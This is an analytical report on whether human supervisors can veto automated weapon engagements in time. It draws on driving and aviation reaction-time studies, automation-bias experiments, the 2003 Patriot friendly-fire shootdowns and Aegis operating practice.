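Most of the errors were in choosing which action to take. Participants rarely missed the stationary car. In 498 answers to hazardous clips of all lengths, they said only 18 times that they did not need to intervene. They intervened needlessly in 29 of 377 answers to safe clips, or about 8%. A weapon supervisor has a simpler choice than a driver, since he only has to stop the engagement or let it run. He might therefore do better than 75% to 80%, but only if the machine's mistake is as obvious as a car standing in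 the road.

Participants could also decide correctly without full awareness of the scene. When a car blocked the left lane, 31% of those who correctly steered right did not place a nearby car in that lane afterwards. This somewhat weakens critics' inference that a supervisor with poor situation awareness can't judge a particular shot.

At the end of the one-second clips that contained a hazard, only 10% of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror, compared with 48% when there was no hazard. Lu and colleagues compare this to "weapon focus", the tendency of witnesses to a crime to stare at the gun and remember little else. A symbol for a missile heading straight at the console might well have the same effect on a radar operator when the useful evidence is elsewhere on the display.

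People take longer to notice hidden dangers than visible ones. The simulator study *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared drivers who resumed control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a possible hazard with drivers who had been driving all along. Those resuming control needed at least eight seconds to spot a pedestrian hazard that had not yet developed as reliably as the others did.

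Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to adopt a five-second minimum based on research of this kind. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* argues that people can't build even minimal awareness in under about three seconds, that their comprehension improves until about seven, and that further time adds little. The three-second figure fits the experiments fairly well, and three seconds to look plus two to choose happens to equal five. The seven-second figure fits only counting cars, since judging their positions took 12 seconds and their speeds more than 20.

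ARI takes its upper limit from research in which soldiers became worse at telling friend from foe when position updates were delayed by about ten seconds. But a pause before firing is a different problem, because the display can keep updating during the pause. ARI also exempts defences against rockets, shells and other incoming munitions, so its rule would leave out many of the weapons that give people the least time to intervene.

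The driving results apply only partly to radar operators. Judging speed was the slowest part of the task for drivers, who had to infer it from how the scene changed. A radar system measures and displays speed, so a trained operator should judge it faster. Identifying the object should take the operator longer, because a driver can see that a car is a car, while an operator has to infer from several clues whether a track is a missile or a friendly jet. None of the driving experiments timed this kind of identification.

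### Four seconds on paper, more than ten in the simulator

Pilots are closer to weapon crews than drivers are, because they are trained professionals who work from instruments. The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case of designers assuming that such people would correct a machine in time. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but the software would act again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high. Two other switches disconnected the stabiliser's motor.

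Boeing concluded that pilots could react to an unwanted activation within four seconds. This conclusion helped get the failure classified as "major" rather than something more severe, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result "catastrophic", as the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes. Boeing did not tell the regulator, although the result appeared in six internal reports over several years, according to CBS News. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong.

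One test pilot's slow reaction is weak evidence on its own, but Boeing's other simulator tests were also easier than a real failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing simulated the stabiliser's movement but not the faulty sensor that could cause it. In a real aircraft, the same sensor fault also set off a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, along with alerts about conflicting speed and altitude readings. Pilots in the air therefore had to recognise the stabiliser problem while dealing with several warnings that were absent from the simulator.

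Three crews met the fault in service, and they responded in three different ways:

- On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the crew countered several activations, used the cutout switches, reconnected them, saw the problem return and disconnected them for good. They landed safely.
- The next crew of the same aircraft countered more than 20 activations in about six minutes, the last few only partly. The aircraft crashed and killed all 189 people on board.
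- On an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the first activation lasted nine seconds. The captain partly countered it about three seconds after it ended, so about twelve seconds after it began. The crew later used the cutout switches, but the aircraft remained badly out of trim, and recorded data suggest that someone reconnected the system before the crash. All 157 people on board died.

The second crew vetoed the machine repeatedly, so they were evidently able to press the right switch. But they did not recognise the fault behind the activations or apply the procedure that would have ended them. More time for each veto would have helped only if they had used it to identify the fault and the right procedure.

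A weapon crew would have some advantages over these pilots. Boeing had assumed that pilots did not need to know that MCAS existed, whereas a supervisor knows that his weapon can fire by itself, and his main tool is the control for stopping it. But a missile attack also brings several alerts at once. The three flights are an unrepresentative sample, because investigators study crews that got into trouble. They show that well-trained people sometimes need more than ten seconds, but not how often.

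### Approving an action or objecting to it

Human-factors researchers have compared being in the loop, which they call management by consent, with being on the loop, which they call management by exception.

In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper asked 12 people to supervise one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. Participants worked under manual control, management by consent and management by exception. Some received perfect advice from a decision aid and others received advice that was right 95% of the time, without knowing which they had. Participants performed clearly better under management by consent than under either alternative. With only 12 participants the result is suggestive at best, and searching for targets leaves time for approvals, unlike defending against an incoming missile.

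Requiring a person's consent before the machine acts also fails, even with people far more experienced than these. In 2001 Olson and Sarter had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Each descent contained a conflict, either within the instruction or in how the automation proposed to carry it out. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, particularly when they were short of time. They did worst when the automation did more than they expected.

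Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who studies automation, reported a similar result in 2004 from experiments in which operators redirected simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight with a computer's help. They tended to accept the computer's recommendation even when it was wrong, so requiring their approval did not ensure that they checked it.

More intervention can also make things worse. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from a carrier. The flight computer sets the right angle for the climb, and a pilot who adjusts it is more likely to cause a crash. The pilot monitors the launch and remains responsible for it. A defence system that shoots down shells is arguably closer to this case than to the 737 MAX, as long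 as it has identified its targets correctly.

### Believing the machine

The pilots and missile operators who let wrong proposals through may have been hurried, or they may have believed the machine. Experiments on automation bias partly separate these explanations. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect and some without. Students with the aid missed events it failed to mention, which students without it usually caught. They also followed its wrong directions when other instruments, which they knew to be fully reliable, contradicted it. Kahn and colleagues call the second error an error of commission, and a supervisor makes the same kind of error by accepting a wrong classification.

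ARI asserts that time pressure makes such errors more frequent, but an experiment published by Rosbach and colleagues in 2025 gave a more mixed result. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. The advice improved the estimates overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led the experts to abandon a correct assessment. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it appeared to make the resulting errors worse. Pathologists see the tissue as well as the advice, so they have independent evidence that a radar operator often lacks.

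People's knowledge of AI also affects how much they rely on it. In an experiment published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and gave some of them advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the size of these effects is little guide to how a missile crew would behave. But the pattern suggests that a short introductory course could leave operators more trusting than no course at all.

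### Which windows leave time for judgement?

The measurements suggest roughly the following limits for the weapons described earlier. Except for the C-RAM and Patriot, the figures cover the time from detection to firing, so the supervisor has less time than they show.

| Override window | What a supervisor could plausibly do | Reported times for weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | React to a signal without judging the target | C-RAM: half a second |
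| 1 to 3 seconds | Stop an engagement that looks wrong at a glance, and often be too late | |
| 3 to 10 seconds | Catch a mistake that is obvious on the display | Mantis: 4.5 seconds; Goalkeeper, Crotale and Pantsir-S1: about 6; S-400: 9 to 10 |
| 10 to 60 seconds | Compare several pieces of evidence, and perhaps still misread an unfamiliar fault | |
| A minute or more | Also ask another unit | Patriot in Kuwait: about one minute |

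The evidence rules out judgement in the first row and very nearly in the second. The critics are right about speed in these cases, and training can't help much, because even the best-prepared subjects need a moment to look before they choose. But an operator may have already formed a judgement, for example by watching a track for a minute before it meets the criteria for an engagement. The operator then only has to press the button, and one or two seconds may be enough for that.

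The premise in the third row is too strong as a general statement. Most people can act within five seconds, and after three seconds of looking they usually choose sensibly if the danger is in plain sight. They do much worse with dangers they have to infer. A supervisor with six seconds might therefore stop his weapon from engaging a track moving far too slowly to be a missile, but fail to recognize a friendly jet whose descent resembles a missile's. With longer windows, lack of time explains less of the failure, and the second Lion Air crew failed despite having minutes.

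No experiment described here timed a trained crew vetoing engagements on a real weapon console. Armed forces may have such timings from their own simulators, but the public debate relies on studies of drivers, pilots and students. Real crews could do better or worse than these subjects. One crew member may have to tell another to press the switch, which takes extra time. Crews also practise far more than laboratory subjects do, but what they practise matters as much as how often, and the content of training came into question for the Patriot crews of 2003.

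The largest gap in the evidence probably concerns rare mistakes. In the main part of Lu and colleagues' experiment, 16 of the 28 clips contained a hazard, so participants expected trouble. If 20 in 1,000 engagements were wrongful, a supervisor would see 49 correct ones for every wrong one, and for a good weapon the ratio would be much higher. To measure a supervisor's chance of stopping a wrongful engagement, an experimenter would have to run long watches with trained crews, insert a wrong track only occasionally, and vary the time available to stop it from one second to a minute. The experimenter would also have to count the correct engagements that crews stopped by mistake, since a crew that expects a test will veto more.

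## What happened when Patriot crews could have stopped a launch in 2003?

American Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Both times, trained crews were in charge of a weapon that could fire by itself, unlike in any of the experiments on drivers and pilots. Critics of human supervision cite both shootdowns, but the people involved made different mistakes in each case.

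### A minute with almost nothing to check

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. It was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun descending towards its airfield when the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The crew had reasons to believe the display. Their battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, FlightGlobal reported, and was following up to 50 tracks at the time. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and the Ministry of Defence found that they had complied.

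The British board of inquiry thought the aircraft would probably have survived if the crew had waited, because the computer would have reclassified the track as its flight path changed. But if the object had been a missile, a crew that waited could have lost its radar and perhaps some of its people. The Army had also taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the board, crews trained mainly on generic threats and too little on the threats Iraq actually posed or on recognising false alarms.

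McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, doubts that the crew could have used the time to find out more. McCarthy thinks the radio relay to the battalion was too slow for a conversation about an approaching missile. A working data link would have given the crew identifications from outside sources such as AWACS, the radar aircraft that watch a whole region's airspace. Without the link and the Mode 1 codes, the crew depended on a single form of IFF.

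Other people had much longer to prevent the accident. McCarthy points out that battalion headquarters could have told the battery by voice to narrow its missile criteria, and that the crew could have typed the new ones in by hand. The planners who wrote the return procedures could have allowed for the Patriots' positions and range, and the Tornado might then have flown a different route. All eight contributory factors the board listed were in place before the missile symbol appeared.

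### One minute or ten seconds?

ARI's figure of under ten seconds from detection to impact conflicts with the board's one minute, and a rough calculation shows that it can't be right. FlightGlobal put the range of the shot at 25 kilometres. An interceptor launched at the instant of detection would have had to average more than two kilometres a second, or about seven times the speed of sound, to cover that distance in under ten seconds. The top speed usually quoted for Patriot interceptors is about five times the speed of sound.

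An older version of the figure, in Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), is harder to dismiss. Hawley wrote that crews have very little time to decide about ballistic missiles, and gave "less than 10 seconds" for the Tornado case. That is physically possible because the figure covers only the decision, and Hawley's team had read documents from the official inquiries. But he mentions it in passing, in a sentence about ballistic missiles, and the computer had not classified the Tornado as one. The British board was investigating this one accident and had American witness statements, so its figure deserves more weight. The two figures could both be right if Hawley's ten seconds began later, say when the computer marked the track for engagement, but neither document specifies a starting point.

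On either account, the crew had more than the five seconds that ARI wants to guarantee. ARI concedes that the accident doesn't prove that such a minimum would have prevented it.

### Who fired at the Tornado?

As early as April 2003, the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* raised the automated engagement mode as a possible cause of the shoot-downs. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) put "Shoot-downs believed to be in this mode" beside the entry for automatic mode. Hawley leans the same way, writing that both accidents had been waiting to happen since the Army first switched Patriot to automatic.

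The evidence that a person ordered the launch is stronger. British and American investigators both described the crew as firing, and the Ministry of Defence's remark about what would have happened if the crew had delayed makes sense only if firing was up to them. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. Patriot fired at friendly aircraft only twice, and the F/A-18 launch was automatic, so they can only be describing the Tornado launch.

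The two views are easier to reconcile if a battery could be automatic against one kind of target and semi-automatic against another. Hawley's account of the second shootdown suggests that it could, because he says the batteries were in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode". The computer had classified the Tornado as a different kind of missile, so the crew may still have had to approve the launch. Some doubt remains because the mode is not given in the British summary.

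If the crew did approve the launch, they were in the loop, and the shootdown was a failure of approval, not of a veto. The case would then provide little evidence on whether a supervisor can stop an automatic engagement in time. It would also count against the idea that requiring approval solves the problem, because the crew had about a minute and approved the shot even though doing nothing was probably the safe course for them.

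### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado accident, Patriot units left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before an engagement.

This arrangement resembles having a person in the loop, but the person who returns the launchers to ready does not approve any particular track. That order removes the only obstacle to every engagement the software has already selected. If three tracks met the criteria at that moment, a single order could launch missiles at all three.

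On 2 April 2003, radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director, who oversaw engagements from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the launchers prepared in case the battalion needed to fire. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order allowed the first available launcher to fire at once. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know about the setting or forgot it under pressure. Human-factors specialists call this a mode error, an action that would be right in one of a machine's settings but is wrong in its current one.

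The crew launched a PAC-3, the newer of the two Patriot interceptors used in the war, at a ballistic missile that did not exist. The PAC-3 switches on its own seeker as it nears its target, and in this case the seeker detected the F/A-18, which, as Hawley puts it, was in the wrong place at the wrong time. He has never believed that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

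In Hawley's later account, the track that Patriot classified as a ballistic missile was separate from the F/A-18. This is more precise than several other accounts, including his own 2007 report, which say that Patriot misclassified the aircraft itself. The difference matters to anyone supervising such a weapon. A supervisor who asked whether the track was a friendly aircraft would have correctly answered that it was not, when the useful question was whether the track corresponded to any real object.

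The director could still have aborted the missile after launch. According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*, the F/A-18 pilot noticed the missile and tried to dodge it, so at least some seconds passed before it hit. The Army's board of inquiry recommended the reprimand because it concluded that the evidence available by then was enough to justify aborting. Hawley called this hindsight. By his account, the director was preparing for a possible engagement and had not meant to start one, so the director had to realise that the order had launched a missile before thinking about stopping it.

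### Two errors in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, spent ten months reviewing Patriot's performance in the war. In a short public summary of its classified report, the board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The coalition deployed up to 40 American fire units, or batteries, and 22 from four other countries. They engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles did any damage. Patriot was not assigned to defend against aircraft in this war, though it could protect itself against anti-radiation missiles.

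American Patriot units made 11 engagements during the 30-day campaign, and 2 of them, or 18%, were wrongful. The record looks far better when measured against the roughly 41,000 flights that coalition aircraft made, because two wrongful engagements amount to one for every 20,500 flights.

Both figures are correct. They differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,600 to one (41,000 flights to nine missiles), which the board rounded down to 4,000 to one. With so many friendly flights and so few missiles, even a tiny error rate produces a noticeable share of wrongful engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 ballistic missiles and Patriot had engaged all of them, the same two mistakes would have made up 0.2% of its engagements. To bring the share down to 1% with only nine real missiles, Patriot would have had to make no more than one mistake in about 450,000 flights,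 or about 1/22 of its actual error rate.

The results also differed by type of target. Ten of the 11 engagements were of supposed ballistic missiles, and nine of those were correct. The remaining engagement was of a supposed anti-radiation missile, which was actually the Tornado. Crews had good reason to trust the system about ballistic missiles but much less reason to trust it about anti-radiation missiles, and their training does not seem to have covered that difference.

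Two accidents are too few to support exact rates. A standard 95% confidence interval for 2 wrongful engagements out of 11 is about 2% to 52%. The rate per flight is also rough because one aircraft might pass several Patriot radars and another none. Multiplying 60 fire units by 41,000 flights gives about 2.5 million possible sightings of friendly aircraft, and the Defense Science Board likewise put the number in the millions.

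These figures also don't show how many wrongful engagements the crews prevented, because there is no wreckage to investigate when no missile is launched. In one close call on 25 March, an American F-16 pilot targeted by a Patriot radar fired first and disabled it. Trench Art quotes an F-16 pilot as saying that Patriots were "locking us up on a regular basis". These incidents don't show whether people stopped the system from firing or whether it would not have fired anyway.

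The board identified three shortcomings behind the friendly-fire incidents:

- Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly. Many training exercises had already shown this, and the board was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix.
- Patriot, AWACS and Aegis shared far less information than commanders tended to assume, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's procedures, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks, and this war was nothing of the kind. Operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

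Its remedy for the third was to give operators more involvement and control, which would mean changing software, displays and training together.

### How automatic mode became the normal setting

Hawley traces the mismatch to the origins of automatic mode. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told him that its engagement logic came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there would have been few friendly objects to hit and little concern about mistakes. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where telling tracks apart is much harder.

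Patriot inherited a mode that was mostly all-or-none. Once a crew selected it, they had few "decision leverage points", Hawley's term for places where an operator can influence what the software does next. The software's logic also handled ordinary cases well but ambiguous ones badly. Someone had to deal with the ambiguous cases, and according to Hawley, nobody had properly worked out what that work involved, whether operators could do it, or how to train them for it.

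When Patriot was fielded in 1984, the Army's guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. There were anecdotal reports that Patriots nearly engaged friendly aircraft, but none did, and the Army was very pleased with automatic mode after the war. By 2002, Kahn and colleagues report, automatic mode was the default in official guidance.

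Meanwhile the Army used less experienced crews and shortened their training. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for "rote drills" that left little room for judgement, and said the system was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Crews became quick at the steps of an engagement, and units treated success in the drills as proof that they were ready for duty. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but according to Hawley, operators were not taught this in training. The result was automation bias across the whole organisation.

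Long stretches with nothing to do made the crews' job harder. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described it to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley has a stake in this account because he warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper. But the Army's board and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training and operator control. His diagnosis is weaker in using one explanation for two different accidents. His complaint that automatic mode is all-or-none fits the F/A-18 accident closely. But if a person approved the Tornado launch, the complaint explains little about that accident, and the drills and misplaced trust explain much more.

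### What the Army changed

The first change came after the F/A-18 accident, when the Air Force, which controlled the Army's Patriot units, withdrew their authority to engage anything, even in self-defence. From then on, a crew could fire only when an Air Force controller specifically authorised it. Trench Art, drawing on a history of the air war, also reports that commanders barred crews from setting their launchers to fully automatic.

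The rule put a person in the loop again, but one who was further away and whom crews had to contact first. Some of Iraq's missiles left little time for that. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides give the Al Samoud a total flight time of three to four minutes, and a radar sees only part of the flight. Hawley thought that asking permission was often impractical against ballistic missiles, and that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. There were no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage, so the rule did no harm and was not tested during the war. In 2017 Hawley wrote that the Air Force still held engagement authority for all Patriot shots.

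The Army later replaced the standby precaution with a software setting called Weapon Safe. Standby had simply blocked every launcher, but when Weapon Safe is on, an operator must explicitly consent before the system engages a track (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). In this report's terms, Weapon Safe moves the operator from on the loop to in the loop.

The Army also tried to give decision-makers better information. It added a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion command post after concluding that two people in a van could no longer run engagements alone. Instructors began to include situations like those of 2003 in training and showed trainees how to question the system's classifications. In Hawley's view, perhaps the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong.

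Hawley cites later tests as evidence that the problems outlasted the war. The Army wrote a software upgrade partly to fix what had gone wrong in Iraq and began training a unit to test it in 2005. During the test, he says, simulated friendly-fire engagements and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The upgrade had made Patriot more complex, and the Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more training to use it. In 2011 the Pentagon's head of operational testing said much the same about a later version. The Army also routinely reassigned Patriot crew members before they had become expert.

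No armed force appears to have published findings on which operating mode the system was in during any later Patriot friendly-fire case, so it is hard to say whether these changes would have worked in another war.

Most of the changes rely on people choosing better than the software. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, warns against relying on this. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, and friendly fire accounted for 17% of US casualties in the main fighting in Iraq in 2003. CNA's examples of fallible human judgement include a sniper who mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter and a helicopter crew that attacked a convoy carrying women and children. It also includes the F/A-18 shootdown, which is fair to the extent that the shootdown began with a mistaken order.

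### Was time, information or understanding of the mode missing?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had enough time to do something other than fire. More time would still have helped, but mostly by letting the radar gather more evidence as the aircraft continued its descent, rather than by giving the crew longer to think.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado probably understood the mode, since they had to approve the shot. They did not understand how easily a friendly aircraft could meet the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. In *Appropriate autonomy*, a letter to Armed Forces Journal, Scharre suggested that Patriot's and Aegis's mistaken engagements may have happened partly because crews did not understand the limits of the automation. This seems right for the Tornado. A crew that knew how broad the criteria were would have had a reason to wait, even with no radio contact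 and no transponder signal.

In the F/A-18 shootdown, the main failure was that the director did not remember the batteries were in automatic mode. The display also showed a missile that wasn't there, and a link to another radar might have exposed the error. But the director had not yet decided to fire. If he had remembered the mode, he could have left the launchers on standby while he looked for confirmation, and the false track might have disappeared.

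The supervisor had little time only because of his own order. He thought it would give him more time to decide, but it took away the time he had. A longer warning before launch would have helped only if it had made clear that a launch was coming. Critics point to too little time, too little independent information and a habit of deference, but none of these fully covers this case, because the supervisor did not know there was an engagement to veto.

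Weapon Safe addresses the second accident fairly directly, because readying a launcher no longer authorizes it to fire. It probably would not have prevented the Tornado shootdown. That crew already had to approve the launch, and with the same symbol, training and lack of a transponder reply, they would presumably have approved it again.

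## How do crews keep control of the Aegis system when it fires by itself?

The US Navy's Aegis system can also launch missiles without anyone's approval, but the Navy teaches its crews to use automatic fire much more sparingly than the Army taught Patriot crews before 2003. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre argues from the record of Aegis ships that people can run such a weapon with very few accidents. His case relies on how crews prepare the automation and on a key that can block every launch.

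### Four settings

Aegis connects a warship's radar to its missiles and other weapons. The Navy first fielded it in 1983, and more than 80 of its ships carried it when Scharre wrote. The system's setting determines how much of an engagement its computer, called Command and Decision, carries out.

| Setting | What the system does | What a person must do before a launch | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
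| Manual | Shows the tracks | Carry out the whole engagement | in the loop |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution, the data a missile needs to reach its target | Decide to fire | in the loop |
| Auto SM | Does more of the preparation | Take a positive action to fire | in the loop |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets its criteria | Nothing, but a person can halt the engagement | on the loop |

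The name Auto SM is misleading because a person still has to fire the missile. SM stands for Standard Missile, the ship's main defensive missile. Kahn and colleagues liken Auto SM to Patriot's semi-automatic mode and Auto-Special to Patriot's automatic mode.

A captain can apply different settings to different threats at the same time. Scharre's example is a ship that uses Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which may give less warning. Its crew would be in the loop for aircraft and on the loop for missiles. This protects friendly aircraft only if the system and the crew can tell aircraft from cruise missiles. If the system misidentified a jet as a cruise missile, the automatic rule would apply and nobody would have to approve the shot.

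### Rules written before the voyage

The Navy calls the instructions that govern these settings doctrine statements. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a Navy commander for the Naval War College, describes them as if-then rules that operators load into the computer. A rule can refer to a track's position, height, speed, course, identity and reply to an IFF interrogation, and to whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater.

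A hypothetical rule might have Aegis engage any air track that is below 200 feet, faster than 400 knots, heading for the ship and not answering IFF. A jet returning to its carrier at 5,000 feet would not meet this rule, even if its transponder were dead. If the crew removed the height limit to cover missiles diving from above, a fast jet heading for the ship with a dead transponder would meet it. On an Aegis ship, the captain makes this trade-off for the waters the ship is about to enter.

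Months before a deployment, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors drafts the rules from the expected missions and the intelligence about the region, and the captain approves them. The crew groups the rules into packages for two kinds of situation, one with time to examine each threat and one with more incoming missiles than people could handle. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre, told Scharre that he would assign the packages for the second situation to a single button.

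Only the captain may activate the rules, unless the captain has delegated that authority in writing to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons during a watch. Galluch said he had spent months at a time in the Persian Gulf with no rules active, because a crew firing by hand can respond quickly enough to one or two missiles. He would want automatic fire if cruise missiles came from several directions while the ten or twelve people on watch were also fighting patrol boats and controlling aircraft.

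Scharre concludes that Aegis automation reflects the captain's intent, whereas Patriot's reflected the intent of designers who had written its rules years earlier. The contrast is slightly too sharp, since the Patriot crew in Kuwait could have typed in narrower missile criteria if headquarters had told them to. Montgomery's interviews with Aegis operators also weaken it. The operators distrusted the system partly because they did not understand how the doctrine statements interacted. A captain can approve each rule and still not foresee their combined effect.

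Some rules also operate before any weapon is involved. Kahn and colleagues describe separate doctrines that send IFF interrogations automatically, label tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile, and take tracks that look like clutter off the display. A captain who keeps every weapon on manual may therefore still judge targets by labels the software assigned.

### One key for every weapon

The Fire Inhibit Switch can block a launch whatever the software does, even after a fault or a forgotten setting. A red light comes on when someone inserts the switch's key. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green and makes the weapons live. While the light is red or the key is out, no voltage can reach a missile to ignite it.

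Crews also use the switch to test their rules. When a ship reaches its patrol area, the crew activates the doctrine statements with the weapons blocked and watches whether any ordinary traffic would make the system fire. This gives the captain some idea of how often the rules would pick wrong targets, before anyone can get hurt. A similar test in Kuwait might have shown that the missile criteria were broad enough for a descending Tornado to meet. However, the test covers only the traffic that passes the ship during it, and the radar and IFF equipment may work differently on a later day.

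### The demonstration at Dahlgren

Scharre watched a crew use these controls in a simulator at the training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia. Galluch played the ship's captain, and qualified sailors did the jobs they would do at sea. They fired at one simulated track at a time:

- In manual, the sailors prepared the shot step by step. The tactical action officer turned the key to green, and a sailor fired on Galluch's order. The whole process took well under a minute.
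- In Semi-Auto, the computer prepared part of the shot, which cut the time by more than half.
- In Auto SM, the computer prepared more of it, and the crew again turned the key and fired.
- In Auto-Special, the officer kept the key at red until Galluch told him to turn it. The computer fired after what Scharre calls "a handful of heartbeats".
- In a second Auto-Special run, Galluch ordered the crew to abort the missile after launch. They pressed a button, and a few seconds later it disappeared from the radar display.

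The officer turned the key back to red as soon as a missile launched. Scharre had expected the crew to sit back in Auto-Special, but they kept hold of the key, which he took to mean that they did not trust the automation.

The runs show that the controls work and that a practised crew can use them quickly. They provide little evidence of whether a crew would catch a mistake. Each run had a single track, which the instructors had put there to be shot at, and the abort came on Galluch's order, so nobody had to notice that anything was wrong. The earlier model of the veto treated the chance of responding in time and the chance of recognising a wrongful engagement as separate factors, and the Dahlgren runs did not test the second.

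In the fourth run, too, the crew may not have been on the loop at all. Auto-Special does not fire while the key is at red. The officer turned the key after the track had appeared, so turning it amounted to approving that engagement, which effectively put the crew in the loop. Montgomery draws the same conclusion about Navy practice in general, writing that the Navy has put a deliberate human break before the launch, which turns supervision into approval.

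But the officer's key enables every weapon at once and is not tied to any particular track. The order that brought Patriot's launchers to ready in April 2003 worked the same way, and it released a missile that the tactical director had not meant to fire. An Aegis crew is less likely to make that mistake, because the captain has to switch the automatic rules on and the crew practises turning the key with those rules active. Even so, a crew that turns the key with ten qualifying tracks on the display has approved firing on all ten, including any it has not looked at.

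In the earlier example, twelve missiles arrive within 30 seconds, or one every two and a half seconds. If the computer needs about five seconds to fire once the key is green, two more missiles will have arrived by the time the first shot leaves, so the officer can't use the key to choose between them. Turning it to red after every shot would also leave the ship unable to fire for part of the attack. The crew would have to leave the key at green, which puts them fully on the loop in the kind of attack Galluch wanted Auto-Special for. The officer can still turn the key back to red if something looks badly wrong, but that blocks the correct launches along with the wrongful ones.

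Keeping the key at red is also risky. Montgomery opens her paper with a fictional scene in which a destroyer is patrolling near a Chinese-held reef with the key off and Aegis set to wait for permission. Supersonic missiles hit the ship less than five seconds after the alarm. The scene illustrates her argument that relying on a person to make up for a system nobody trusts becomes more dangerous as missiles get faster, but it is not evidence that such an attack would succeed.

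### Similar machines, different habits

Aegis and Patriot have a common history. In the late 1960s the Pentagon studied whether the Army and the Navy could build one air defence system between them, and decided that full commonality was impractical. The two systems still automate much the same steps, according to Kahn and colleagues, who attribute the differences in use to the two services. They, Scharre and Hawley describe these contrasts:

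| | Aegis | Patriot in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for automatic fire | The ship's crew writes and tests them for each deployment | Designers wrote most of them years earlier |
| Usual setting | No automatic fire unless the captain expects a fight | Automatic by default in the Army's guidance |
| Person deciding | A captain; Galluch had 18 years' experience when he took command | A 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training, in the Tornado case |
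| Identifying tracks | Several qualified sailors, who can do it by hand even in an automatic mode | A small crew trained to trust the software |
| Practice | Daily use at sea | Drills and long, quiet watches |

Hawley told Scharre that operating the system every day gives Aegis crews accurate feedback about how good they are. Patriot crews trained in what he called a "sham environment", and the Army judged their commanders by how many trained crews they kept ready, so they had a reason not to make the training too hard. He doubted that the Army could match the Navy's rigour.

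Montgomery offers another explanation, that the Navy is cautious largely because of where its ships go. Aegis ships often patrol in peacetime among other countries' ships and airliners, where one mistaken missile could start a conflict, while Patriot crews in 2003 had a narrow job in the middle of a war. Both explanations could be true, but Montgomery's implies that the Navy might become less cautious in a major war.

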